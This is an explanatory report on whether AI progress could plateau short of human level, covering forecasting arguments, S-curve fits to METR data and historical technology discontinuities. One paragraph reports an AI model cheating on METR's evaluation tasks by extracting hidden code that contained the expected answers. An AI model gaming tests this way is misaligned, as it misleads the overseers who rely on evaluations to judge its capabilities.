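# Could AI progress stall before it matches the human brain? Jumps, plateaus and the record of past stalls

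## What is the argument that AI progress could stop short of the human brain?

Human-level AI is artificial intelligence that performs the cognitive tasks people perform about as well as people do, whether or not it works like a brain. Researchers have worked towards it since the 1950s, and forecasters have predicted when it will arrive for almost as long. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) collected some of these predictions: the statistician I. J. Good expected an "ultraintelligent machine" by 2000, the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge expected greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil expected human-level AI by 2030. Some forecasters arrive at a date by extending a trend, often in computer hardware, until it reaches the human level.

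AI itself has lately improved fast. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 experts, describes systems that pass licensing exams in law and medicine and write working software from simple prompts, which no system could do reliably three years earlier. The same systems fail at some basic tasks. Whether such progress must carry on to the human level is a separate question, and people who doubt it reason roughly like this:

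1. Human-level AI depends on solving some problems that nobody has solved yet.
2. Solutions to problems of that kind come as breakthroughs, and nobody can schedule a breakthrough.
3. Therefore a record of past improvement, however long, does not guarantee that AI will reach the human level. Progress could halt for years at a problem without a solution.

The argument concludes only that AI progress could stop short of the human brain, and it puts no probability on a halt. Because breakthroughs follow no schedule, the next one could come next month as easily as in forty years, so the argument gives as much reason to expect sudden leaps as long waits. It depends mostly on its first premise. If current methods would reach the human level simply by growing larger, AI would need no further breakthrough and the argument would fail.

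*An Analogy For The State Of AI*, a blog essay from about 2020 by the roboticist Rodney Brooks, illustrates that premise with aircraft. Brooks compares deep learning, the technique behind current AI, to the engine that made powered flight possible. Aircraft then improved for a century and changed war, trade and travel, but no amount of improvement would have taken one to the Moon. Getting there took rockets, which work on different principles. Brooks places human-level intelligence on the Moon and adds that nobody knows how strong the gravity is. If Earth had the same density but twice the diameter, its surface gravity would double, and today's chemical rockets probably could not reach orbit.

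Brooks admits that he held the belief before he found the analogy, so the essay explains his view better than it supports it. A reader commenting on the essay also pointed out a weakness in the analogy. There is only empty space between the Earth and the Moon, but there are many partial abilities between today's AI and a human mind. These are useful in themselves, and each may teach researchers something about the next.

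A blockage is an unsolved problem or missing resource that stops a method from improving further. A plateau is a period in which a measure of progress stays nearly flat. A discontinuity is a sudden advance far above what the earlier trend predicted. Its size is measured in years of progress at the old rate, so a gain that would have taken ten years but comes all at once is a ten-year discontinuity. An AI winter is a period of reduced funding and interest in AI research after the field fails to meet expectations, as happened in the 1970s and again from the late 1980s. AI winters and plateaus can occur independently.

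### How developers build current models

Today's leading models are neural networks, which are made of layers of simple units, loosely inspired by nerve cells, that pass numbers from one layer to the next. Each connection between units has a strength, a number called a weight or parameter. Developers run examples through the network rather than writing its rules by hand, and a training algorithm adjusts the weights a little after each error to make the next error smaller. In a network for images, the first layers learn to detect edges and simple shapes, and deeper layers combine these into patterns such as faces.

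The first stage of training is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict a very large amount of text or other data, typically by repeatedly guessing the next word. This takes a great deal of compute, the amount of calculation used to train or run a model. Researchers noticed that models improve predictably as developers increase the compute, the data and the number of parameters. They call these increases scaling, and the patterns of improvement scaling laws. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), a working paper for the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, reports that since 2010 the number of parameters in leading models has grown by a factor of 2.4 a year, the training data by 2.6, and the compute by more than four. It also warns that scaling laws are patterns in past data, "not immutable rules".

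After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for successful outcomes. They give it problems whose answers are easy to verify, let it work step by step, and reward reasoning that reaches the right answer. OpenAI's o1 models made this approach prominent in 2024. These models also spend more compute on each question, which improves their answers. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026*, earlier gains came largely from bigger models and more data, but gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from training done after pretraining and from extra compute when the model is used.

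Hobbs and colleagues, who worked from information up to October 2025, name several abilities in which machines then trailed people and where an unsolved problem might lie. These include learning continually from experience, checking one's own reasoning and solving unfamiliar problems. They add that gains from reinforcement learning seem to carry over to other tasks less well than gains from pretraining, and to come fastest where answers are easy to check, as in mathematics. None of this proves a breakthrough is necessary. Developers currently make up for weak memory by letting models take in more text at once and store and retrieve notes. Hobbs and colleagues think many small improvements of this kind might gradually approximate continual learning.

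### Four claims about a "limit"

Someone who predicts that AI will hit a limit may be making any of four claims. The strongest is that there is a permanent ceiling, so no machine will ever reach the human level. The second is a long pause, in which progress stops for years or decades, but AI could still reach the human level later. The third is a slowdown, in which AI keeps improving but each gain takes longer than the last. The fourth is that one method stalls while another advances. For example, if larger pretraining runs had stopped producing better results in 2024, models could still have improved through reinforcement learning.

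Hobbs and colleagues wrote scenarios for 2030 that distinguish a halt in AI progress from a slowdown. In "Progress Stalls", existing methods run into fundamental limits after 2025 and nobody finds an innovation on the scale of the transformer, the network design behind most current models. In "Progress Slows", researchers have already made the easy gains and the rest arrive gradually. In the other two scenarios, rapid progress continues or accelerates. Hobbs and colleagues judged all four plausible and assigned no probabilities. The stall scenario ends in 2030 and leaves open what happens next, so it does not describe a permanent ceiling. It also starts from the abilities of late 2025, so results from 2026 can already count against it. The UK Government's *AI Scenarios 2030* sorts the same period into three trajectories, in which progress has slowed, continued or taken off, and has no separate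 category for a complete halt.

While a pause in AI progress lasts, it looks the same on a graph as a permanent ceiling. To tell them apart, we need an argument about what is possible at all.

### The existence argument, and what it leaves open

As far as anyone can tell, the human brain is a physical system, so at least one arrangement of matter reaches human-level intelligence. Chalmers gives two versions of this existence argument. In the first, the brain is a machine, people will eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour, and the simulation will then be a human-level AI. In the second, evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should in principle be able to produce it much faster.

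The philosophers J. R. Lucas and Hubert Dreyfus and the physicist Roger Penrose argued, on different grounds, that no computer program can reproduce human thought. Chalmers answers that even if they are right about programs, the brain may still be a mechanism of some other kind, and engineers could build on whatever processes it uses. John Searle and Ned Block argued that a perfect simulation might still lack a mind, but this report defines human-level AI by performance, so their objection does not apply. A limit below human level would require something stronger, such as a non-physical process that steers the brain and that nobody can imitate. Chalmers sees little evidence for such a process but does not consider the matter entirely settled. Evolution may also have needed enormous luck to produce human intelligence, or a history too complex for anyone to repeat.

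On balance, the permanent ceiling is the hardest of the four claims to defend. But the existence argument doesn't say when AI will reach the human level. When Chalmers writes that AI will come "before long", he means within centuries. In 2010 he said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, and he put the chance of it before 2100 at somewhat over one half. So a person can be certain that the human level is possible and still expect a fifty-year pause on the way. The argument also doesn't favour any particular method, because the existence of brains leaves open whether a network trained on text will reach the human level.

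This is also why matching the brain and copying it need separate treatment. A machine only has to do what people do to match the brain. Copying it would mean building a whole brain emulation, a computer simulation of a particular brain that is detailed enough to reproduce its function. That requires scans and measurements that nobody yet has for a human brain. A delay in getting them need not hold up models that learn from text, and a stall in language models would be little evidence that brain scanning will stall too.

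### The complexity brake and Kurzweil's reply

Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and his colleague Mark Greaves combined the two in one of the best-known statements of the sceptical case, *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011), an article for *MIT Technology Review*. They argued against Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns, which holds that technologies tend to improve exponentially. Kurzweil had used it to predict a "singularity" around 2045, after which machines would improve so fast that nobody could foresee the consequences.

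Allen and Greaves accepted that hardware might keep getting faster, but argued that fast hardware running today's software is not intelligent, and that smarter software first requires a deep scientific understanding of human cognition. They said this understanding grows unevenly, through slow laboratory work and occasional flashes of insight, and that important conceptual breakthroughs "don't arrive when predicted". They also expected progress in understanding the brain to slow as it proceeds, because the deeper scientists go into a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need to describe it and the more complicated their theories have to become. They called this effect the complexity brake.

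Allen and Greaves had written that Kurzweil's so-called laws "will work until they don't". Kurzweil answered in the same magazine about a week later, in *Kurzweil responds* (2011). In extracts reprinted in the blog post *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011), he compares technology to a gas. Nobody can predict the path of one particle, but the laws of thermodynamics describe the whole gas very precisely. Similarly, he argues that individual research projects are unpredictable but the overall trend is not. He also accuses his critics of confusing a technology with the larger trend it serves. In the 1950s, for example, engineers shrank vacuum tubes until they could go no further, and as that limit approached, research pressure grew for a replacement.

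The comparison with a gas works only if progress is the sum of many small, largely independent contributions. That is a fair description of progress in the price and speed of computers. If human-level AI instead depends on two or three particular ideas, there are too few to average over, and the wait for any one of them could be short or very long. The vacuum tube was eventually replaced, but research pressure had made that only more likely, not certain.

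Kurzweil's other main point is that the brain's design is small. He estimates that the design, which is held in the genome, takes up only tens of millions of bytes, far too little to specify some 100 trillion connections one by one. He concludes that the brain must repeat its parts, with about a billion similar pattern-recognising units in the cortex. He grants that experience adds a great deal of information, but AI systems can learn from experience too. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that every circuit in the brain needs its own explanation. But it only limits the size of the design, and a small design can still take a very long time to find.

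*Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, an analysis by AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasting, breaks the article into premises and finds the same gap in the sceptics' argument. Allen and Greaves need to show that progress is too slow to cover the remaining distance by 2045, but they didn't measure the rate of progress or the distance.

Events since 2011 have weakened one step in Allen and Greaves's argument. Developers have built systems that pass professional exams without relying on a deep theory of human cognition. *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes even the inner workings of current models as poorly understood. So the complexity brake may well slow neuroscience, but it would have much less effect on a method that finds its own solutions through training. Their wider point that conceptual breakthroughs arrive irregularly still stands, because it does not depend on brain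 science being the bottleneck.

### What kinds of blockage are possible

Chalmers's list of obstacles helps to sort the ways AI progress could stop short of the human brain. He was writing about progress beyond the human level, where machines might design ever more intelligent successors, but most of the obstacles also apply to progress up to that level.

Chalmers begins with structural obstacles, which lie in the nature of intelligence or of the search for it. One is a possible upper limit on how intelligent any system can be. This is largely not a worry for human-level AI, because people already exist, so the limit can't be below human intelligence. Diminishing returns are a more serious obstacle. Chalmers imagines a 10% improvement that makes possible a further 5%, then 2.5%, and so on. However many steps follow, the compounded gain never exceeds about 21%. If the human level were 30%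 above the starting point, this method would level off below it without anything visibly going wrong.

Chalmers also considers a search that improves designs by small steps and gets stuck when no small step helps, even though better designs exist. He thinks this is less likely than it sounds, because intelligence can vary in so many ways that some small improvement is usually available, and because designers can jump to a different approach. Such a jump is the unscheduled breakthrough in the sceptics' second premise, so his answer makes a ceiling less plausible but leaves a long pause quite possible.

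The next kind of obstacle is a correlation obstacle, where a machine might improve enormously at one thing, such as programming, without improving at others. The doubts about how far reinforcement learning carries over from mathematics to work that is harder to check are of this kind. Some measures of AI would then keep rising while others went flat, and whether AI had "stalled" would depend on which abilities one counted.

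The remaining obstacles prevent people from using abilities they already have. Some are circumstances, such as a war or a shortage of energy or money. Others are motives, since people may lose interest in building human-level AI or governments may forbid it. Chalmers thought motives were the most likely obstacle to a singularity. He also noted that the boundaries between kinds of obstacle are blurred, since a laboratory without enough electricity could be described as unable to build a system or as able to build it but held back.

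David Thorstad later argued in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022) that Chalmers had failed to answer the case for scepticism, because a singularity rests on implausible assumptions about growth. But his argument is about machines that improve themselves until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people, so one can accept all of it and still expect AI to reach the human level.

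A deliberate halt, such as a ban, also falls outside the argument from breakthroughs, because it isn't caused by an unsolved problem and work could resume whenever people changed their minds. On a chart of AI performance, though, a ban would look much like a wait for a new idea.

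## Why can the same record be read as a smooth trend, a series of jumps or a plateau?

Even while AI is improving, a chart of its performance is hard to read. Many technologies follow an S-curve, a path of growth that starts slowly, speeds up, then flattens near a ceiling. The standard formula for one is the sigmoid, or logistic, function:

σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Here x is time and e is a constant, about 2.718. The function rises from almost 0 to almost 1 and passes 0.5 at x = 0. This halfway mark is the inflection point, where growth starts to slow.

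When x is well below zero, e^(−x) is so large that adding 1 to it hardly matters, and σ(x) is almost equal to e^x, which is exponential growth. At x = −4 the S-curve is at 0.0180 and the exponential at 0.0183, a gap of 2%. At x = −2 the S-curve is 12% below the exponential, and at x = 0 the exponential is twice as high. Someone who has only early readings, with ordinary measurement error, can't tell which curve the readings follow.

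*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) gives the same curve as an equation for growth, dA/dt = kA − kA²/K, where A is the level of capability, k the initial growth rate and K the ceiling. The proportional growth rate is therefore k(1 − A/K). This slowdown gives little warning of the inflection point. A technology at a tenth of its ceiling is growing only 10% more slowly than it would with no ceiling, yet it will reach the inflection point after about 3.2 more of its original doubling times. That is about 22 months if the original doubling time was seven months, and about 13 months if it was four.

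METR, a Berkeley non-profit that evaluates AI systems, tracks each model's time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, that the model completes with a given probability, usually 50%. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains why METR doesn't fit an S-curve to these figures. METR has seen no sign of growth slowing, and fitting only the early part of an S-curve can turn small differences in the data into "wildly different asymptotes", meaning ceilings. This is a good reason to distrust any particular ceiling read off the chart. But the chart doesn't rule out a ceiling, because the early data would look much the same with or without one.

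### Two S-curves in a row

Suppose that capability depends on two technologies, one of which arrives later and multiplies what the first has achieved:

capability = σ(x − 4) × (1 + 9σ(x − 12))

The first technology reaches its halfway point at x = 4. The second reaches its halfway point at x = 12 and, once mature, raises capability to ten times what the first could deliver alone.

| x | First technology | Multiplier from the second | Capability | Growth since the previous row |
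|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.018 | 1.00 | 0.018 | |
| 4 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 28-fold |
| 8 | 0.98 | 1.16 | 1.14 | 2.3-fold |
| 12 | 1.00 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 4.8-fold |
| 16 | 1.00 | 9.8 | 9.8 | 1.8-fold |
| 20 | 1.00 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 1.02-fold |

At x = 8, an observer who takes these readings sees growth fading. The first technology has used up 98% of its potential, and it would be reasonable to forecast that capability will level off a little above 1. Growth was slowest near x = 7 and has begun to pick up, but this is easy to miss because the second technology has added only 16% so far. Over the next four steps, capability rises nearly fivefold. After x = 16, growth practically stops because there is no third technology.

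Another observer has only the four readings from x = 4 to x = 16. An exponential that doubles every 2.6 steps fits them with an R² of 0.97. (R² is the share of the variation that the fitted line explains, here on a logarithmic scale, and 1 is a perfect fit.) This exponential predicts a capability of 33 at x = 20, where the true figure is 10. The example is a little unfair to people who extend trends, because four points are easy to fit. But it shows that a good fit can't prove that a single process is behind the growth, or that the growth will last.

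A smooth curve may therefore depend on continued breakthroughs. Kurzweil saw the replacement of the vacuum tube as a reason to trust the overall trend. A sceptic can cite the same history to show how many separate inventions the trend has needed.

The record of failed plateau forecasts is ambiguous in the same way. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, recall that critics saw deep learning reaching diminishing returns in 2022, and that progress has so far continued past every predicted plateau. They add that a plateau could still come. In the worked example, people at x = 16 could also point out that the last plateau forecast, at x = 8, had been wrong, even though they were about to reach a real plateau.

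### An S-curve fitted to METR's data

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, preprint, February 2026) applied this reasoning to METR's measurements of 15 models that METR had classed as state of the art at release, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025. METR had found that time horizons doubled about every seven months over this period, with an R² of 0.98, and had reported that an S-curve fitted to its data would have its inflection point far in the future. The S-curve fitted in the preprint had its inflection point on 6 June 2025, which had already passed.

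They then proposed a model in which a time horizon is the product of a base ability, which comes largely from pretraining, and a reasoning multiplier, which comes from training models to work through problems step by step. The equation has the same form as the one in the worked example. When both parts follow S-curves, the fitted inflection points are 21 November 2024 for base ability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. On this account, base ability had begun to level off as scaling became too expensive, and reasoning, which OpenAI's o1-preview introduced in September 2024, kept the total rising. In this model, the total also levels off unless another breakthrough of similar size follows.

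Ge and colleagues also proved a result for a simplified case in which capability is the product of several S-curves with evenly spaced inflection points. When k technologies are all in their early stage, capability grows roughly as e^(kx). Each technology that levels off lowers the k in the exponent by about one, so growth continues more slowly. After the last inflection point, capability stays between a quarter of its ceiling and the ceiling. On a logarithmic chart, the line bends gradually, with no obvious break where a technology levels off.

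They compared the fits by mean squared error, the average of the squared gaps between predicted and measured time horizons. The single S-curve had an error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. The two-part model had an error of 204 when both parts were S-curves and 2,875 when both were exponentials. A version built from splines, which are flexible curves with no fixed shape, had an error of 512.

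These numbers are weaker evidence for the S-curve than they seem. Ge and colleagues chose the single S-curve to minimise this error, whereas METR fitted its exponential to the logarithm of the time horizon, so that missing by a factor of two counted equally for a model with a four-minute horizon and one with a two-hour horizon. When the errors are measured in minutes or hours instead, almost all of the total comes from the few models with the longest horizons. Ge and colleagues say that the comparison "is not fair". They also point out that they judged every curve on the data it was fitted to, that their two-part models have more adjustable parameters than METR's, and that nobody has validated the assumption that the two abilities multiply. They wanted to show that a plateau is plausible, and they accept that continued exponential growth is too. Fitting an S-curve can't show that there will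 be a plateau, because every S-curve ends in one, though it can suggest a date.

Later measurements allow a better test. An S-curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point. Around June 2025 the leading models were OpenAI's o3, with a time horizon of 1 hour 32 minutes, and then xAI's Grok 4, with 1 hour 50 minutes. These are METR figures, listed by the forum user tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*. The single S-curve should therefore level off between three and four hours. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, published seven weeks before the preprint, was already about five hours. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that by November 2026 GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

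So the single S-curve has failed. The two-part model is harder to judge because its forecast separates from METR's only in July 2026, but continued doubling through the autumn counts against it as well. This evidence does not affect the claim behind both models that if the trend depends on new breakthroughs, it will end when they do. Whether it does is a question about how AI models improve, which Ge and colleagues leave to people who know the technology.

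### How the vertical axis makes or hides a jump

Whether an advance looks like a jump also depends on the scale. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a time horizon of about five hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. That seven-hour increase was more than language models had gained in their entire history up to then. But it was only 1.3 doublings, compared with about six between GPT-4, whose time horizon was four minutes, and Opus 4.5. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* uses the logarithm of the time horizon, which turns steady doubling into a roughly straight line.

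At the old rate of one doubling every seven months, 1.3 doublings would take about nine months, but they came in two and a half months. That would be a small discontinuity. But the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks that long. Even if the figure for Opus 4.5 were exact, the advance could have equalled anywhere from less than one month to more than two years of progress at the old rate.

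Equal distances on a logarithmic chart may not represent equal improvements. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. They used which systems had solved each task to estimate its difficulty for AI, then compared that difficulty with the time people needed. Longer tasks were generally harder, but difficulty barely changed between about two and 30 minutes. A slightly better model could therefore move from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one. Going from 30 minutes to five hours, also a tenfold increase, took a much larger improvement.

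When Nguyen and Fithian tested their curve on tasks they hadn't used to fit it, it predicted success better than a straight-line version of METR's method on all 12 of their scores. They don't dispute the exponential growth in METR's chart, but their result means that some of the rise through the two-to-30-minute range was easier to achieve than it looked.

Scoring rules can make an even bigger difference. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same set-up, for example by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives the model's time horizon as about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 hours if those runs are left out, and more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success. Compared with Opus 4.6, the lowest figure suggests a plateau and the highest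 suggests a jump of more than four doublings. METR considers none of the three figures robust.

The slope of the trend is more reliable than any single point on it. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) varied the assumptions about how long people take to complete METR's tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every case, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An apparent jump by one new model is therefore much weaker evidence than a change that persists across several models.

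### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers had already argued about jumps and measurement in 2022 and 2023. Jason Wei and colleagues collected tasks, such as multi-digit arithmetic, on which small language models scored close to chance and models above a certain size did far better. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lacked it and larger ones had it. Extrapolating from the small models' results would not have predicted these abilities, so scaling seemed to produce jumps that nobody could foresee.

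In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo at Stanford replied that most of these leaps came from the way researchers scored the answers. Many of the tests gave credit only for fully correct answers. If a model gets each digit of a ten-digit sum right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p^10. As p rises steadily from 50% to 80% to 99%, the share of fully correct answers shoots up from 0.1% to 11% to 90%. When Schaeffer and colleagues switched to measures that gave partial credit, much of the suddenness disappeared.

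The same arithmetic can produce a false plateau. If p rises from 30% to 50%, the share of fully correct answers stays at or below 0.1%, so a chart of the scores shows no progress. A real stall and a hidden improvement would look the same on the chart until the improvement was nearly complete.

Schaeffer and colleagues made a strong case that a score can jump without a jump inside the model. But they didn't show that strict scoring is always wrong. Someone who needs the correct sum can't use an answer with only nine of its ten digits right, so for that person the useful ability does arrive suddenly, even if a finer measure could have predicted it. Their argument also doesn't rule out that some abilities appear abruptly on every reasonable measure. In September 2026, Gusev and Bernal Neira still described the question as debated.

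Small gains in reliability also compound over long tasks, as Sinha and colleagues showed in a 2025 paper that Ge and colleagues cite. If a single mistake ruins a task, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time has an even chance of completing 69 steps in a row. At 99.9%, it has an even chance of completing 693. This improvement of less than one percentage point looks like a plateau near 100% on a chart of accuracy per step, but like a tenfold rise on a chart of task length.

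## How often have other technologies jumped or stalled?

AI's own record is short and open to several readings, so some forecasters have looked at the history of other technologies. For its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, extended until 2020), AI Impacts searched for sudden advances in fields from cotton ginning to nuclear weapons, to learn how surprising a sudden advance in AI would be.

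### How AI Impacts counted jumps

AI Impacts (2019) started from about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have advanced abruptly, gathered by asking on Facebook and Quora, offering a bounty, and searching Google Images for graphs with sudden rises. The researchers then looked for measures with enough historical data, such as the pounds of cotton one person could gin in a day. They ended up with 38 trends in about 21 areas, and never finished investigating some fifty of the suggestions.

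They measured each jump as the number of years the gain would have taken at the old rate, minus the years it actually took. Suppose a measure had been rising by two units a year, stood at 600 units five years ago, and now stands at 800. The gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years. Where a trend had been exponential, they extended the exponential instead of a straight line.

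AI Impacts counted every discontinuity worth at least ten years of progress at the past rate, and called those worth at least 100 years large. A big step in a sparse or erratic series isn't very surprising, so a researcher also judged whether each discontinuity clearly broke with the past trend. Those that did are called robust.

The researchers found 88 discontinuities of ten years or more, in 20 of the 38 trends. Thirty-nine were large, but only 14 of those were also robust. These 14 occurred in 12 of the 38 trends (32%). Only ten events accounted for all 14, since one event can move several measures at once.

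| Event | Year | Measure | Size in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | about 2650 BC | Height of structures | over 1,000 |
| First transatlantic telegraph | 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| SS Great Eastern | 1858 | Size of ships | about 400 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph | 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun | 1918 | Altitude | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight | 1919 | Speed of a military payload | 351 |
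| George Washington Bridge | 1931 | Length of bridge span | over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons | 1945 | Explosive power by weight | about 7,000 |
| Intercontinental missile | 1957 | Speed of a military payload | about 500 |
| YBa2Cu3O7 superconductor | 1987 | Superconducting temperature | 140 |

Even in this collection, most progress came in smaller steps. On average, large robust discontinuities made up 14% of the total progress in a trend.

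### Explosives, telegraph cables and superconductors

AI Impacts compared explosives by how many kilograms of TNT would do the same work as one kilogram of each. Over about a thousand years, chemical explosives went from roughly 0.5 to 2 on this scale, which is two doublings. The first nuclear weapons reached about 4,500 in 1945, eleven more doublings at once. At 500 years per doubling, that jump equals about 5,600 years of progress at the earlier rate, not far from AI Impacts' figure of about 7,000. Extending a straight line through the same round numbers instead gives three million years. There was clearly a jump, but its size in years depends heavily on which curve one extends.

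*Discontinuous progress in history* (Katja Grace, 2020) suggests several reasons why the atomic bomb was such an abrupt advance. Physicists had only recently discovered nuclear fission, which releases far more energy than any chemical reaction. A chain reaction also needs a critical mass of material, so there was a threshold to cross. And the Manhattan Project spent about $23 billion in 2018 dollars, presumably far more than anyone had spent on explosives research before. Once the unplanned discovery of fission had made the bomb possible, a government's decision to fund it determined when it arrived.

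The first transatlantic telegraph cable brought a jump in speed, but only for short messages. Until 1858 a message from New York to London went by ship, and the fastest ships took over a week. The cable carried a 98-word message in 16 hours. At that speed, a text of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship. AI Impacts found no discontinuity in the total bandwidth of transatlantic cables from 1956 onwards.

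The first cable also failed after about a month, and eight years passed before another one worked. Grace attributes most of the delay to a lack of support. The last year was lost because a new cable broke and sank after the ship had laid more than a thousand miles of it. Engineers already knew that a cable could carry messages across the Atlantic, so the delay wasn't caused by a missing idea. Grace thinks one persistent promoter, Cyrus West Field, may have shortened it by years.

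The third case, superconductivity, comes closest to the breakthroughs that AI sceptics have in mind. A superconductor is a material that loses all electrical resistance below a certain temperature. Mercury, the first one known, does so at 4.2 kelvin (room temperature is about 295 kelvin). Physicists discovered this in 1911, and the record temperature then rose by an average of 0.41 kelvin a year. They explained superconductivity in 1957, and understood the theory to rule it out above about 30 kelvin.

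In 1986 researchers found a superconductor with a threshold of around 30 kelvin in an unexpected class of material, ceramics containing copper and oxygen. The next year a related compound, YBa2Cu3O7, passed 90 kelvin, a jump equal to 140 years of progress at the earlier rate of 0.41 kelvin a year. By 1988 the record was near 125 kelvin. The supposed ceiling had applied only to the materials physicists were considering, and nobody could have predicted these advances from the earlier trend or the theory.

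Some jumps were easier to foresee. In 1903 the Wright brothers' aircraft could fly at about 30 mph, close to the average speed of the fastest ocean liners a few years later. Aircraft then improved steadily, but the speed record for crossing the Atlantic was unaffected until an aircraft could fly the 1,600 miles without landing. When one did in 1919, aircraft were about four times as fast as the liners, so the record rose about fourfold in a day. Someone who had followed both the speed and the range of aircraft could have predicted the jump.

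Jumps also tended to come with a lasting change in the rate of progress. Fifteen of the 38 trends had at least one sharp change in rate, and in fourteen of them a sharp change coincided with a discontinuity. AI Impacts estimated that progress in superconductors went from 0.41 kelvin a year before YBa2Cu3O7 to 5.7 after it. Grace calls this pattern a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a sudden advance in AI would be a reason to expect more fast progress, at least for a while.

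### Chess and image recognition

Two of the investigation's cases were about AI, and neither contained a discontinuity of more than ten years. The chess case used the Swedish Chess Computer Association's rating of the best program in each year from 1984 to 2018. These ratings followed such a smooth trend that a program four years ahead of it in 2008 stands out. The image recognition case used the share of pictures that entrants in the annual ImageNet contest mislabelled. AlexNet, the neural network that won in 2012 and helped revive the approach, was only a few years ahead of the earlier trend.

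This is weaker evidence for smooth progress than it sounds. The AlexNet comparison rests on two years of earlier results, which is too little to establish a trend. Ten years is also a very high bar in a field that moves quickly. At METR's old rate of one doubling in time horizon every seven months, a model that multiplied the time horizon by 32 overnight would astonish AI researchers, yet it would be a discontinuity of just under three years. To reach ten years, it would have to multiply the time horizon by more than 100,000. So the chess and AlexNet results do little to rule out jumps large enough to matter in practice.

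### Is 32% too high?

The 32% figure is almost certainly too high for technology in general, because the researchers deliberately looked for jumps. AI Impacts acknowledges this and treats the figure as a loose upper bound. The bound isn't strict because the researchers examined some trends over short periods and may have missed jumps outside them.

Whether something counts as a jump can also depend on the curve fitted to the earlier trend. AI Impacts measured the size of the Royal Navy's largest warships from 1637 to 1876 by tonnage and by displacement. If one expects linear or exponential growth, the tonnage series contains eleven jumps equal to more than ten years of progress at the earlier rate, and the displacement series contains six. If one fits a hyperbola, a curve that steepens until it becomes infinite at a finite date, neither series contains any. Fitting a hyperbola also reduces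 the jump made by the Great Eastern, a passenger ship about five times as heavy as any before it, from 400 years to 11 or 13.

The hyperbola fits the past well, but it implied ships of unlimited size by the late 1860s. Instead, the Great Eastern lost money for years, and about forty years passed before anyone built a larger ship. A curve that accounts for a jump only by forecasting something impossible is a poor explanation. Still, the example shows how much a count of jumps depends on a researcher's choice of curve.

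A more serious objection is that 16 of the 38 trends measure what AI Impacts calls product features, which are good to have but are not the main point of the product, such as the size of a ship. These averaged 4.6 discontinuities each, compared with 0.7 for the other 22. A measure that few people are trying to improve can jump when someone finally has a reason to improve it. The Paris Gun, which Germany used to shell Paris from 75 miles away in the First World War, shot 25 miles into the air, when the previous known record was about one mile. Its shells were small, and it was too inaccurate to target anything smaller than a city. Grace suggests that such a gun may have been feasible for some time but not worth building.

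AI developers compete hard to make their models more capable, which should make leaps of this kind rarer in AI but does not rule them out. Physicists had been trying to raise the superconducting temperature since 1911, and it still jumped when they came across a new class of material.

The opposite mistake is also possible, because with enough measures one can find a smooth trend behind almost any event. AI Impacts found no clear evidence that early nuclear weapons were a cheaper way to produce an explosion than conventional weapons, so the bomb might not appear as a jump on a chart of cost. But cost does not measure the danger to a city within range of a bomb.

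### Sempere's estimate

The forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to avoid the selection problem by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology, whose editors had presumably not been thinking about jumps. He read about each one, mostly on Wikipedia, and judged that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have one and 18 probably did not. He called 12 of the discontinuities big, which is 24% of the 50 technologies. He guessed that a third of those 12 would count as large and robust under AI Impacts' stricter rules, which would be 4 of the 50, or 8%.

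Sempere's list is closer to a random sample, but his judgements are much rougher. He took no measurements for most of the technologies, and he admits that someone interested in discontinuities may see too many of them. AI Impacts had already studied eight of the technologies on his list and found discontinuities in three, whereas Sempere thought nearly all eight had plausibly made a big jump. Three in eight is close to the one-third he had guessed, but eight cases are too few to show whether his guess is right.

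So perhaps one technology in ten makes a large, robust jump at some point in its history. Sempere puts the chance in any given year at about 0.1% for a technology we know nothing else about. Both figures cover jumps at any time, and the chance that AI makes one just as it approaches the human level, or just in time to end a particular stall, must be smaller than the chance that it makes one at all. Sempere gave a higher overall figure for AI, about 30%, but said he had not reached it in a principled way.

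### Stalls

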